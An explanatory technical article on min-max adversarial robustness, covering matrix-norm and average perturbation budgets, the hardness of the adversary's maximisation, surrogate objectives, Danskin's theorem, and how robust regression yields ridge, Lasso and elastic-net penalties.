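# Min-max adversarial robustness with matrix-norm and expected-norm perturbation budgets, and the surrogates used to solve it

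## What the learner and the adversary choose, and how a perturbation budget is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a statistical or machine-learning model to keep working when an opponent deliberately alters its data. The subject drew wide attention in the 2010s, when researchers found that image classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary photographs mislabel them after changes too small for a person to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these errors to patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace the underlying mathematics to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decisions that minimise the maximum risk.

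The problem has two parties. A learner picks the parameters $\theta$ of a model, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network; in some problems the learner picks a regulariser, a term that steers the fit, instead. An adversary then adds a perturbation $\Delta$ to the data. For a data matrix $X$ with one example per row, correct answers $y$ and a loss $L$, the min-max problem is

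$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\ L(\theta;\,X+\Delta,\,y).$$

The budget $\mathcal U$ is the set of perturbations the adversary can choose from, usually all those whose size is at most some radius. The adversary solves the inner maximisation with $\theta$ held fixed, and the maximum, as a function of $\theta$, is the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues prefer this formulation to defences against particular attacks because a small robust loss guarantees a small ordinary loss under every perturbation in the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented.

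### The order of moves

The learner moves first, knowing the data, the loss and the budget but not the perturbation. The adversary moves second and knows everything, including $\theta$ and the correct answers. Both this order and the adversary's full knowledge are deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

The order of moves matters even in a problem with a single number. Suppose the recorded value is 0, the adversary may move it to any $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the learner predicts $\theta$, and the loss is $(\theta-\delta)^2$. If the learner moves first, the adversary picks the endpoint farthest from $\theta$, so the robust loss is $(|\theta|+1)^2$. The learner's best choice is then $\theta=0$, which gives a loss of 1. If the adversary had to move first, the learner would choose $\theta=\delta$ and the loss would be 0. In general, moving second never hurts a player, so the min-max value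 is at least as large as the max-min value.

Letting each side give its best reply to the other's last move can fail to solve such a problem. In the toy problem, the learner answers $\delta=1$ with $\theta=1$, the adversary answers with $\delta=-1$, the learner moves to $\theta=-1$, and so on forever, with a robust loss of 4 at each of the learner's choices. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model, in a game that has a unique, provably robust equilibrium.

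### Norms for vectors and matrices

A budget needs a measure of size. For vectors the usual choices are the $\ell_p$ norms, $\|x\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$: the sum of absolute entries for $p=1$, Euclidean length for $p=2$, and the largest absolute entry (the max-norm) for $p=\infty$. For matrices there is more choice. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, work with three families. Entrywise norms treat the matrix as one long vector and take its $\ell_p$ norm. Schatten norms take the $\ell_p$ norm of the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Induced norms measure the largest stretch of any input vector, given one norm for inputs and another for outputs:

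$$\|A\|_{a\to b}=\max_{x\neq 0}\frac{\|Ax\|_b}{\|x\|_a}.$$

Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

It stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by $3\sqrt5\approx6.71$ and the direction $(1,-1)$ by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and these two factors are its singular values.

| Norm | How to compute it | Value for $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entrywise $\ell_1$ | sum of absolute entries | 12 |
| Entrywise maximum | largest absolute entry | 5 |
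| Frobenius | root of the sum of squared entries, or of squared singular values | $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ |
| Spectral (also induced $2\to2$) | largest singular value | 6.71 |
| Nuclear | sum of singular values | 8.94 |
| Induced $1\to1$ | largest absolute column sum | 7 |
| Induced $\infty\to\infty$ | largest absolute row sum | 9 |
| Induced $2\to\infty$ | largest Euclidean length of a row | $\sqrt{41}\approx6.40$ |

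The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which never exceeds the nuclear norm. So at equal radius, a spectral budget gives the adversary the largest set of perturbations to choose from, and a nuclear budget gives the smallest.

Every norm has a dual norm, the largest inner product that a vector or matrix can have with an element of size one:

$$\|B\|_*=\max_{\|A\|\le1}\langle A,B\rangle,$$

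where the inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_{p^*}$ with $1/p+1/p^*=1$, so $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. The Frobenius norm is also its own dual, while the spectral and nuclear norms form a pair. For the matrix $A$, the element of spectral norm one with the largest inner product is the rotation $\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, and the product is $20/\sqrt5\approx8.94$, the nuclear norm in the table.

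Dual norms appear throughout the subject because they solve the simplest inner maximisation. Suppose a model computes the score $w\cdot x$ and the adversary adds to $x$ a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The score can then change by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. With $w=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the largest change is 7 if the budget limits the max-norm, 5 if it limits the Euclidean norm, and 4 if it limits the $\ell_1$ norm.

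### Three budgets on two examples

A whole-matrix budget limits a matrix norm of $\Delta$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver use this type for regression. A per-example budget applies the same limit to each row $\delta_i$ separately, as Mądry and colleagues do for images. An average budget limits only the mean size, or the mean squared size, of the rows, so the adversary may spread it unevenly.

Two examples with two features each are enough to show the difference. In the table below, size means Euclidean length and every budget has radius 1.

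| Perturbation of the two examples | Spectral norm ≤ 1 | Each size ≤ 1 | Mean squared size ≤ 1 | Mean size ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ | no (1.41) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ | no (1.41) | no | allowed | allowed |
| $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ | no (2) | no | no (2) | allowed |

The second row shows what is distinctive about the spectral norm. A spectral budget caps the total squared movement of the data set along each direction, since $\|\Delta v\|_2^2=\sum_i(\delta_i\cdot v)^2$ for any unit vector $v$. Under a budget of 1, two examples can move by 1 each at right angles, but only by 0.71 each in the same direction. A per-example budget doesn't limit coordinated movement in this way. An average budget also lets the adversary concentrate the perturbation on a few examples. With a thousand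 examples, a mean size of 1 allows one example to shift by 1,000 if the rest stay put, and a mean squared size of 1 allows a shift of about 32.

Some of these budgets are equivalent. A Euclidean limit on each row is a limit on the induced $2\to\infty$ norm of $\Delta$, and a limit of $\varepsilon^2$ on the mean squared size of $n$ rows is a Frobenius budget of radius $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Results for one budget therefore sometimes carry over to another, but only after the radius is adjusted, and a radius of 1 in one column of the table need not match a radius of 1 in the next. When a probability distribution replaces the finite data set, the counterpart of the average budget is a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions reachable from the original one by moving probability mass a limited distance on average.

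The choice of budget also affects how the inner maximisation can be computed. Under a per-example budget, when the loss is a mean over examples, the maximisation splits into one small problem per example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states that the mean of the separate maxima equals the joint maximum. Under an average budget, or most whole-matrix budgets, a larger perturbation to one example leaves less of the budget for the others, so the problem does not split.

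### Why the adversary's part can be hard

Most successful optimisation methods minimise convex functions or, equivalently, maximise concave ones, where any local optimum is also global. But the adversary often has to maximise a *convex* function over a norm ball. Such a function reaches its maximum at an extreme point of the ball, and there can be very many of these, such as the $2^n$ corners of the cube $\|x\|_\infty\le1$ in $n$ dimensions.

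Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, show how bad this can get by encoding the maximum-cut problem, which asks for the split of a graph's nodes into two groups that puts the most edges between the groups. Build a matrix $M$ with one row per edge, holding $+1$ at one endpoint, $-1$ at the other and 0 elsewhere. Let $x_i=1$ for nodes in the first group and $x_i=-1$ for the rest. Each edge between the groups then contributes $\pm2$ to $Mx$ and every other edge contributes 0. Since $\|Mx\|_p$ is convex, letting $x$ range over the whole cube does not raise the maximum above its value at the corners, and

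$$\max_{\|x\|_\infty\le1}\|Mx\|_p=2\,(\text{maximum cut})^{1/p}.$$

For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three edges, so with $p=2$ the maximum is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Nobody knows a fast method for large graphs. Maximum cut is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Hendrickx and Olshevsky prove that, unless P = NP, for each rational $p\ge1$ there is a fixed relative error that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat when approximating this maximum.

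This holds even without a neural network. If $M$ is a linear model with several outputs that is exactly right on a clean example, and $x$ is a perturbation that changes each feature by at most 1, then the left-hand side is the model's robust loss on that example.

Whether such a problem is hard depends on the pair of norms. Objois and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, list the cases of the induced norm $a\to b$ that are easy for every matrix. The spectral norm is an eigenvalue problem. With $a=1$, the ball's corners are single coordinates, so comparing columns is enough, and with $b=\infty$, each row reduces to a dual norm. According to *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023), Steinberg proved that computing the norm is NP-hard whenever $a>b$, extending earlier work by Rohn on $\infty\to1$. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami (2018),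 in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, report that when $a\ge b$, polynomial-time algorithms can still approximate the norm within a constant factor if 2 lies between $b$ and $a$, but outside that range even nearly polynomial factors are hard to achieve. For matrices without negative entries and $a\ge b$, a change of variables turns the problem into concave maximisation, which Objois and Vladu solve to a chosen accuracy in nearly linear time. That case excludes the maximum-cut matrix, which has a $-1$ in every row.

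For neural networks, the loss is generally neither convex nor concave in the input. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, notes that gradient-based search over perturbations is therefore not guaranteed to find even a nearly optimal one. He treats linear models with a convex loss as a trivial exception. This is correct for a model with one linear score, because the score ranges over an interval and a convex loss is largest at one of the endpoints. The exception does not extend to models with several outputs, as the maximum-cut example shows.

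In the toy problem with $\theta=0.5$, an adversary who starts at $\delta=0.8$ and climbs the gradient stops at $\delta=1$, where the loss is 0.25, but the worst case is $\delta=-1$, where the loss is 2.25. Mądry and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in image classifiers by running projected gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per data set. This method climbs the loss and moves back into the budget whenever it leaves. The runs ended at many different places but at very similar losses. That is fairly reassuring about local search, though Mądry and colleagues note that it cannot exclude isolated maxima that are much higher.

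### Surrogates and what a small value guarantees

When the inner maximisation is too hard to solve, the learner instead minimises an easier objective, called a surrogate. There are three kinds of surrogate, and a small value means something different for each.

The safest surrogate is an upper bound, a function at least as large as the robust loss for every $\theta$. In regression with coefficients $\beta$ and clean residual $z=y-X\beta$, let $g$ be a norm that measures the error and $h$ a norm on the coefficients. If the budget limits the norm of $\Delta$ induced by $g$ and $h$ to $\lambda$, the triangle inequality gives $g(z-\Delta\beta)\le g(z)+\lambda h(\beta)$. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that the adversary can always reach it, so the bound is exact in this case. A small value of any upper bound guarantees a small robust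 loss, but a large value may mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose.

A local approximation replaces the loss by the first terms of its Taylor series around the clean data. To first order, the worst-case loss over $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_*$, where $\|\nabla_xL\|_*$ is the dual norm of the gradient with respect to the input. A small value of this approximation does not guarantee a small robust loss unless the learner also has a bound on the curvature. If the second derivative along any unit-norm direction stays below $H$ in absolute value throughout the ball, the error is at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$. The toy problem attains this bound. At $\theta=0$, its first-order surrogate $\theta^2+2|\theta|$ is 0, while the robust loss and $H\varepsilon^2/2$ are both 1.

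The last option is to keep the min-max form and change the adversary. If the new budget contains the old one, the surrogate is again an upper bound. For the triangle graph, the cube fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt3$, over which the maximum is $\sqrt3$ times the spectral norm of $M$. This bound equals 3, while the true value is 2.83, and it requires one eigenvalue computation. If the new adversary is weaker, the surrogate is a lower bound, and a small value guarantees safety only against the weaker adversary. If the toy adversary may use only $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the learner chooses $\theta=0.5$ with an apparent worst loss of 0.25, but the original adversary can then cause a loss of 2.25. An attack algorithm that stops at a local maximum has the same effect as a weaker adversary.

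One can also change the adversary's objective. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, but the aim is to avoid classification errors. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, compares two perturbations of an image with four possible labels. After the first, the model gives the correct label probability 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51. After the second, the correct label has 0.26 and the others have 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an adversary who maximises it picks the second perturbation, even though only the first causes an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) cites the use of cross-entropy in place of classification error in explaining why adversarially trained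 networks have been less robust than people hoped. The exact maximum of cross-entropy is still useful as a bound. If it is below $\ln2\approx0.69$, the correct label always has probability above one half, so no perturbation in the budget can cause an error.

### Differentiating at the adversary's best reply

To minimise the robust loss by gradient descent, the learner has to differentiate a maximum. The adversary's reply changes whenever $\theta$ changes, and it might seem that the derivative must account for that. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, says when it need not. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$ for the robust loss. The conditions, as Mądry and colleagues state them, are that the budget $S$ is non-empty and compact (for a set of vectors, closed and bounded), that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that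 this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then $\phi$ has a derivative along every direction $h$,

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of best replies. If there is only one best reply $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. The learner may find the worst perturbation, freeze it, and differentiate the ordinary loss there. Roughly, $\delta^*$ was already the best reply, so small adjustments to it gain the adversary nothing to first order. In the toy problem at $\theta=0.5$ the best reply is $-1$, the frozen gradient is $2(0.5+1)=3$, and the derivative of $(|\theta|+1)^2$ is also 3.

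The best reply need not be unique. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states that the result holds as long as all best replies give the same gradient. Where these gradients differ, the robust loss has a kink. If $g$ is convex in $\theta$, the robust loss is convex too, and its subgradients at the kink are the weighted averages of the gradients at the best replies. These subgradients are the slopes of the planes that touch the loss from below at that point. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) extends the theorem to smooth losses that are not convex. If the gradient in $\theta$ changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, the robust loss plus $\tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ is convex.

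Mądry and colleagues wrongly concluded that a step against a nonzero gradient at *any* best reply lowers the robust loss. They proved that the loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, which is valid for a differentiable function but not at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. A simple one is $g=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, which has the robust loss $\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At the origin, every $\delta$ is a best reply. If the adversary returns $\delta=1$, the learner's gradient is $(1,2)$, and a step of any size $t>0$ against it leads to $(-t,-2t)$, where the robust loss has risen from 0 to $3t$. A step along $(-1,0)$ would have lowered it.

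Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions in two other ways. Many contain units whose output has corners, so the loss is not continuously differentiable, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply because the maximum is only approximate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* adds that a substantially suboptimal reply from the adversary can produce a misleading update. The toy adversary stuck at $\delta=1$ produces such an update. At $\theta=0.5$ the learner computes a gradient of $-1$ and moves to a larger $\theta$, away from the optimum at 0.

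In practice the method works better than this theory would suggest. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, and Cevher remarks that the missing descent guarantee does not seem to matter much. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative that combines several maximisers to find a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, it gained robustness faster early in training. But for networks with the common combination of ReLU units and batch normalisation, the ordinary gradient, which uses a single maximiser, still gave better results. Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why.

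## Linear regression with a matrix-norm budget on errors in the data

Linear regression predicts each answer as a weighted sum of features. Ordinary least squares picks the weights $\beta$ that minimise the Euclidean length of the residual $z=y-X\beta$, treating the data matrix $X$ as exact. But instruments, surveys and preprocessing steps all introduce errors into the features, and small changes in $X$ can change the least-squares weights a lot.

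El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, proposed minimising the largest residual that any error of bounded size in $X$ and $y$ could cause. They found that this amounts to a form of Tikhonov regularisation, also called ridge regression, which adds a multiple of $\|\beta\|_2^2$ to the squared loss. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, posed a similar problem. They objected that existing methods put no explicit bound on the size of the errors and could therefore overestimate their effect. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that the Lasso, which penalises $\|\beta\|_1$ and sets many weights to exactly zero, also solves a robust regression problem. Bertsimas and Copenhaver later unified these results in one theorem and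 identified when robust and penalised regression are no longer equivalent.

The problem throughout is

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\lambda}\ g\big(y-(X+\Delta)\beta\big),$$

where $g$ is the norm that measures the residual and $\lambda$ is the radius of a whole-matrix budget.

### The worst perturbation has rank one

After the perturbation the residual is $z-\Delta\beta$, so the adversary influences the loss only through the vector $\Delta\beta$. Suppose the budget limits the norm of $\Delta$ induced by a norm $h$ on the weights and the loss $g$ itself. Then

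$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_{h\to g}\le\lambda} g(z-\Delta\beta)=g(z)+\lambda h(\beta).$$

The triangle inequality already makes the right-hand side an upper bound. To show that the adversary can reach it, Bertsimas and Copenhaver construct a suitable perturbation. It has to make $\Delta\beta$ point exactly opposite to $z$, and as far as the budget allows. By the definition of the dual norm there is a vector $v$ with $h_*(v)=1$ and $v\cdot\beta=h(\beta)$. For $g(z)\neq0$, take

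$$\hat\Delta=-\frac{\lambda}{g(z)}\,z\,v^\top .$$

Then $\hat\Delta\beta=-\frac{\lambda h(\beta)}{g(z)}z$. The new residual is the old one multiplied by $1+\lambda h(\beta)/g(z)$, so its norm is $g(z)+\lambda h(\beta)$. The perturbation is within the budget because $g(\hat\Delta x)=\lambda|v\cdot x|\le\lambda h(x)$ for every vector $x$. If the model fits the data perfectly, so $z=0$, any vector $u$ with $g(u)=1$ can replace $z/g(z)$.

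The matrix $\hat\Delta$ has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of $v$. The adversary moves every example along the same line, by an amount proportional to that example's residual, so the examples that the model already fits worst move farthest. Take two examples with residuals $z=(3,4)$, weights $\beta=(3,4)$, a radius of 0.1 and Euclidean norms for both $g$ and $h$. Then $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and

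$$\hat\Delta=-\begin{pmatrix}0.036&0.048\\0.048&0.064\end{pmatrix}.$$

The residuals become $(3.3,4.4)$, and their length rises from 5 to 5.5, which is $5+0.1\times5$.

The adversary's problem is easy here because the model has only one output and the budget uses the same norm as the loss. It can be NP-hard for models with several outputs. For neural networks, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives a related link between one form of adversarial training and a penalty on an induced norm of the network's derivative.

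### Budgets that give ridge, Lasso and the elastic net

With the Euclidean loss and a spectral budget, $h$ is the Euclidean norm and the penalty is $\lambda\|\beta\|_2$. Frobenius and nuclear budgets of the same radius give the same penalty, although they allow far fewer perturbations. The upper bound still holds because all Schatten budgets of this radius lie inside the spectral one. The worst perturbation, $\hat\Delta$, has only one nonzero singular value, $\lambda$, so all its Schatten norms equal $\lambda$ and it belongs to every Schatten budget. The extra perturbations in the spectral budget move the data in several directions at once, which does not increase the worst-case loss because the model's predictions depend on the data only along $\beta$.

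Xu and colleagues instead limit the error in each feature separately. If column $j$ of $\Delta$ may have Euclidean length at most $c_j$, the robust loss is

$$\|z\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|.$$

The adversary points every column along the residual, with the opposite sign to its weight, so that the contributions add up. With equal limits $c_j=\lambda$, the penalty is $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$, as in the Lasso. This is another case of the theorem above, because limiting every column to length $\lambda$ is the same as limiting the induced $1\to2$ norm to $\lambda$.

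Budgets that constrain the columns jointly give other penalties. Xu and colleagues show that if the budget limits a symmetric norm of the list of column lengths, the penalty is the dual norm of $\beta$. For example, a limit of $\lambda$ on the sum of the column lengths gives $\lambda\|\beta\|_\infty$, because the adversary puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest absolute weight. They also mention errors that affect at most $k$ features when the learner doesn't know which ones. If each affected column can move by at most $\lambda$, the same alignment argument gives a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights.

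The elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties, results from letting the adversary add two perturbations. A preprint of Bertsimas and Copenhaver's paper limits the largest entry of the first to $\lambda$ and the Frobenius norm of the second to $\mu$, and equates the worst-case loss with $\|z\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1+\mu\|\beta\|_2$. The first limit is too loose for this to hold, because a column of $n$ entries that can each reach $\lambda$ can have length $\lambda\sqrt n$. An example elsewhere in the same preprint shows that an entrywise-maximum budget does not reproduce the Lasso penalty under the Euclidean loss. Limiting the length of each column to $\lambda$ instead corrects the derivation. The triangle inequality then gives the elastic net as an upper bound, and the adversary reaches it by aligning both perturbations with the residual.

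For $z=(3,4)$, $\beta=(3,4)$ and limits of 0.1, the worst cases are as follows.

| Budget | Penalty | Worst residual length |
|---|---|---|
| Any Schatten norm ≤ 0.1 | $0.1\,\|\beta\|_2=0.5$ | 5.5 |
| Length of each column ≤ 0.1 | $0.1\,\|\beta\|_1=0.7$ | 5.7 |
| Sum of column lengths ≤ 0.1 | $0.1\,\|\beta\|_\infty=0.4$ | 5.4 |
| Each column ≤ 0.1, plus a second perturbation with Frobenius norm ≤ 0.1 | $0.7+0.5$ | 6.2 |
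| Each entry ≤ 0.1, plus the same second perturbation | not a penalty | 6.48 |

Since $h$ can be any norm, every norm penalty protects against some budget, so a robust interpretation is little reason to prefer one penalty over another. The choice should depend on how closely the corresponding budget resembles the errors in the data. Column limits make sense when each feature comes from its own instrument with a known accuracy, and a Frobenius limit makes sense when only the total error is known.

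Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the budget behind the Lasso can be defined without the $\ell_1$ norm, so the $\ell_1$ penalty need not come from putting that norm into the budget. Their definition requires $\|\Delta\beta\|_2\le\lambda\|\beta\|_0$ for all $\beta$ of norm at most one, where $\|\beta\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights. Applying this to weight vectors with a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, limits the norm of each column of $\Delta$ to $\lambda$, and these column limits in turn imply the requirement for all other $\beta$ in the unit ball. A budget based on the number of features in use therefore leads to the $\ell_1$ penalty. Similar reasoning gives nuclear-norm penalties when the unknown is a matrix.

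### Square-root penalties and ordinary ridge regression

The robust problems above add a norm to the *unsquared* residual length, whereas textbook ridge and Lasso use the squared length. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions coincide up to a change of the penalty coefficient. For ridge, setting the derivative of $\|z\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2$ to zero gives

$$(X^\top X+\mu I)\beta=X^\top y,\qquad \mu=\lambda\,\frac{\|z\|_2}{\|\beta\|_2},$$

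provided that neither $z$ nor $\beta$ is zero. This is the ridge solution with coefficient $\mu$. One can also read the formula backwards, to find which data errors an existing ridge fit guards against. Take one feature with values $(2,1,0)$ and three answers equal to 1. Ridge with $\mu=1$ gives $\beta=0.5$ and a residual length of 1.12, so $\lambda=0.45$. The fit is optimal against errors of total length 0.45 in the feature column.

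The robust solution is exactly $\beta=0$ once $\lambda\ge\|X^\top y\|_2/\|y\|_2$, while the ridge solution only approaches zero as $\mu$ grows. Squaring the robust loss leaves its minimiser unchanged and does not give the ridge objective, because $(\|z\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2)^2$ contains the cross term $2\lambda\|z\|_2\|\beta\|_2$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver remark that equivalence with the true squared loss is possible but needs more complicated budgets.

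El Ghaoui and Lebret also allow errors in $y$. If one Frobenius budget covers both $X$ and $y$, the rank-one argument applies to the weight vector with an extra entry of $-1$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$. This function is smooth at $\beta=0$, so the weights no longer all become zero at a finite radius, unless $X^\top y=0$. The solution still has the ridge form, now with $\mu=\lambda\|z\|_2/\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$. After a singular value decomposition of $X$, the ridge solution takes little computation for each $\mu$, and only this equation remains to be solved. This is consistent with El Ghaoui and Lebret's report that the method takes about as much computation as one such decomposition. If $X$ and $y$ have separate budgets and the errors in $y$ are bounded in the norm used for the loss, those errors add a constant and do not affect the choice of $\beta$.

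Total least squares is the classical method for errors in the features. In its constrained form, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe it, the learner picks the *most favourable* $\Delta$ within the budget, where the robust problem assumes the worst one. Under the Euclidean loss and a Frobenius budget, the objective becomes $\|z\|_2-\lambda\|\beta\|_2$ as long as this is positive, so it rewards large weights instead of penalising them. In the two-example problem, the favourable perturbation shortens the residual to 4.5, and the adversary's lengthens it to 5.5.

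### Why column budgets produce zero weights

The adversary's power to change the data explains why the Lasso sets some coefficients to zero. With one feature $x$ and a column limit $c$, the robust solution is zero exactly when $|x\cdot y|/\|y\|_2\le c$. The left-hand side is the length of the feature's component along the answers $y$. If it is at most $c$, the adversary can remove that component, leaving a feature that is orthogonal to $y$ and useless for linear prediction. For example, the feature $(2,1,0)$ has component $(1,1,1)$ along the answers $(1,1,1)$, with length $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. Subtracting it leaves $(1,0,-1)$, which is orthogonal to the answers, so the coefficient is zero for any limit of at least $\sqrt{3}$.

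Xu and colleagues extend this to many features. If some allowed perturbation of a group of features makes the group irrelevant to the robust fit, then some robust solution gives the group zero weight. In particular, a feature gets zero weight if its projection onto the span of $y$ and the relevant features has length at most $c$. They derive this from the budget, without assuming that a sparse model generated the data.

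Under a Frobenius budget, the worst perturbation moves column $j$ by $\lambda|\beta_j|/\|\beta\|_2$, so a feature with a small weight is hardly disturbed and there is little reason to drop it. Under column limits, even a feature with a tiny weight is perturbed by the full amount. In the example with weights $(3,4)$, the two columns move by 0.06 and 0.08 under the Frobenius budget, and by 0.1 each under column limits.

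Robustness to errors in the features is different from stability, which in learning theory means that the fitted model barely changes when one training example changes. Xu and colleagues prove that sparse algorithms, including the Lasso, cannot be stable in this sense.

### Setting the radius, and the price of pessimism

Xu and colleagues suggest choosing each column limit so that the true error exceeds it only with a small probability. The limit needed depends a lot on what the learner knows about the errors. Suppose a column has 100 entries, each with an independent error of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The expected squared length of the column error is then 1. If the learner knows only this number, the limit must be $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$ for Markov's inequality to guarantee at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the learner also knows that the errors are Gaussian, a limit of 1.12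 is enough, and the Lasso penalty is only a quarter as strong. For errors with a known mean and covariance, Xu and colleagues use semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, to bound the probability of exceeding the limit. These probabilities are for a single column, and the chance that at least one of many columns exceeds its limit can be much larger.

The learner can let the radius shrink as the data set grows. For $n$ examples with $d$ features, the column limit can be written as $\sqrt n\,c_n$, where $c_n$ is the typical error per entry. Xu and colleagues prove that, for data with bounded support and weights that stay bounded, the Lasso's prediction error converges to the best possible for a linear model if $c_n\to0$ while $n\,c_n^{d+1}\to\infty$. They show that the robust loss is at least the expected error under a smoothed version of the data, which approaches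 the true distribution. The second condition forces $c_n$ to shrink very slowly. With ten features, it has to shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/11}$, which is still 0.28 at a million examples. The Lasso was already known to be consistent, and Xu and colleagues present their argument as the contribution.

Even a well-chosen radius can give a very pessimistic estimate, because real errors are seldom aligned with the residual. For example, suppose there are 100 examples with two features, the weights are $(3,4)$, the residual has length 50, and all 200 entries have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1. These errors raise the expected squared residual by $n\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2=25$, which increases the root-mean-square length from 50 to 50.25. An adversary whose Frobenius budget equals the typical size of these errors, $\sqrt2$, can increase the length to 57.07, a rise nearly thirty times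 as large. Minimising the expected squared residual under the random errors is exactly ridge regression with $\mu=n\sigma^2$, so random errors are a better explanation of textbook ridge than an adversary is.

Using known structure in the errors can reduce the pessimism. For example, if the columns of $X$ are shifted copies of one signal, an error in the signal appears in every column, and the matrix $\Delta$ is constant along its diagonals (a Toeplitz matrix). The rank-one perturbation usually lacks this structure, so the penalty is then only an upper bound on the worst case. El Ghaoui and Lebret show that the learner can still solve the structured problem in polynomial time. The difference between the bound and the structured worst case can be large. Suppose a calibration error scales all of $X$ by up to 1% either way, the fitted values have length 50, and the residual has length 5 and is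 orthogonal to them. The worst-case residual length is $\sqrt{25+0.25}\approx5.02$. If the adversary could point the same shift of 0.5 along the residual, the length would reach 5.5.

*Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the squared residual minus the smallest squared residual that a least-squares fit could have reached on the same perturbed data. A fit is therefore not penalised for error that no linear fit could have avoided. The aim is a compromise between a fit tuned to the worst data and the fit one would choose knowing the true data.

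### Loss and budget with different norms

So far the budget has measured $\Delta\beta$ in the same norm as the loss. When the norms differ, we first find which shifts $u=\Delta\beta$ the adversary can produce. An entrywise $\ell_q$ budget allows exactly the shifts with $\|u\|_q\le\lambda\|\beta\|_{q^*}$, because Hölder's inequality gives this bound and a rank-one matrix attains it. A Schatten budget allows $\|u\|_2\le\lambda\|\beta\|_2$, and a budget on the induced $a\to r$ norm allows $\|u\|_r\le\lambda\|\beta\|_a$. In each case the shifts fill an $\ell_r$ ball whose radius $R$ depends on the weights, and the adversary maximises $\|z-u\|_p$ over this ball.

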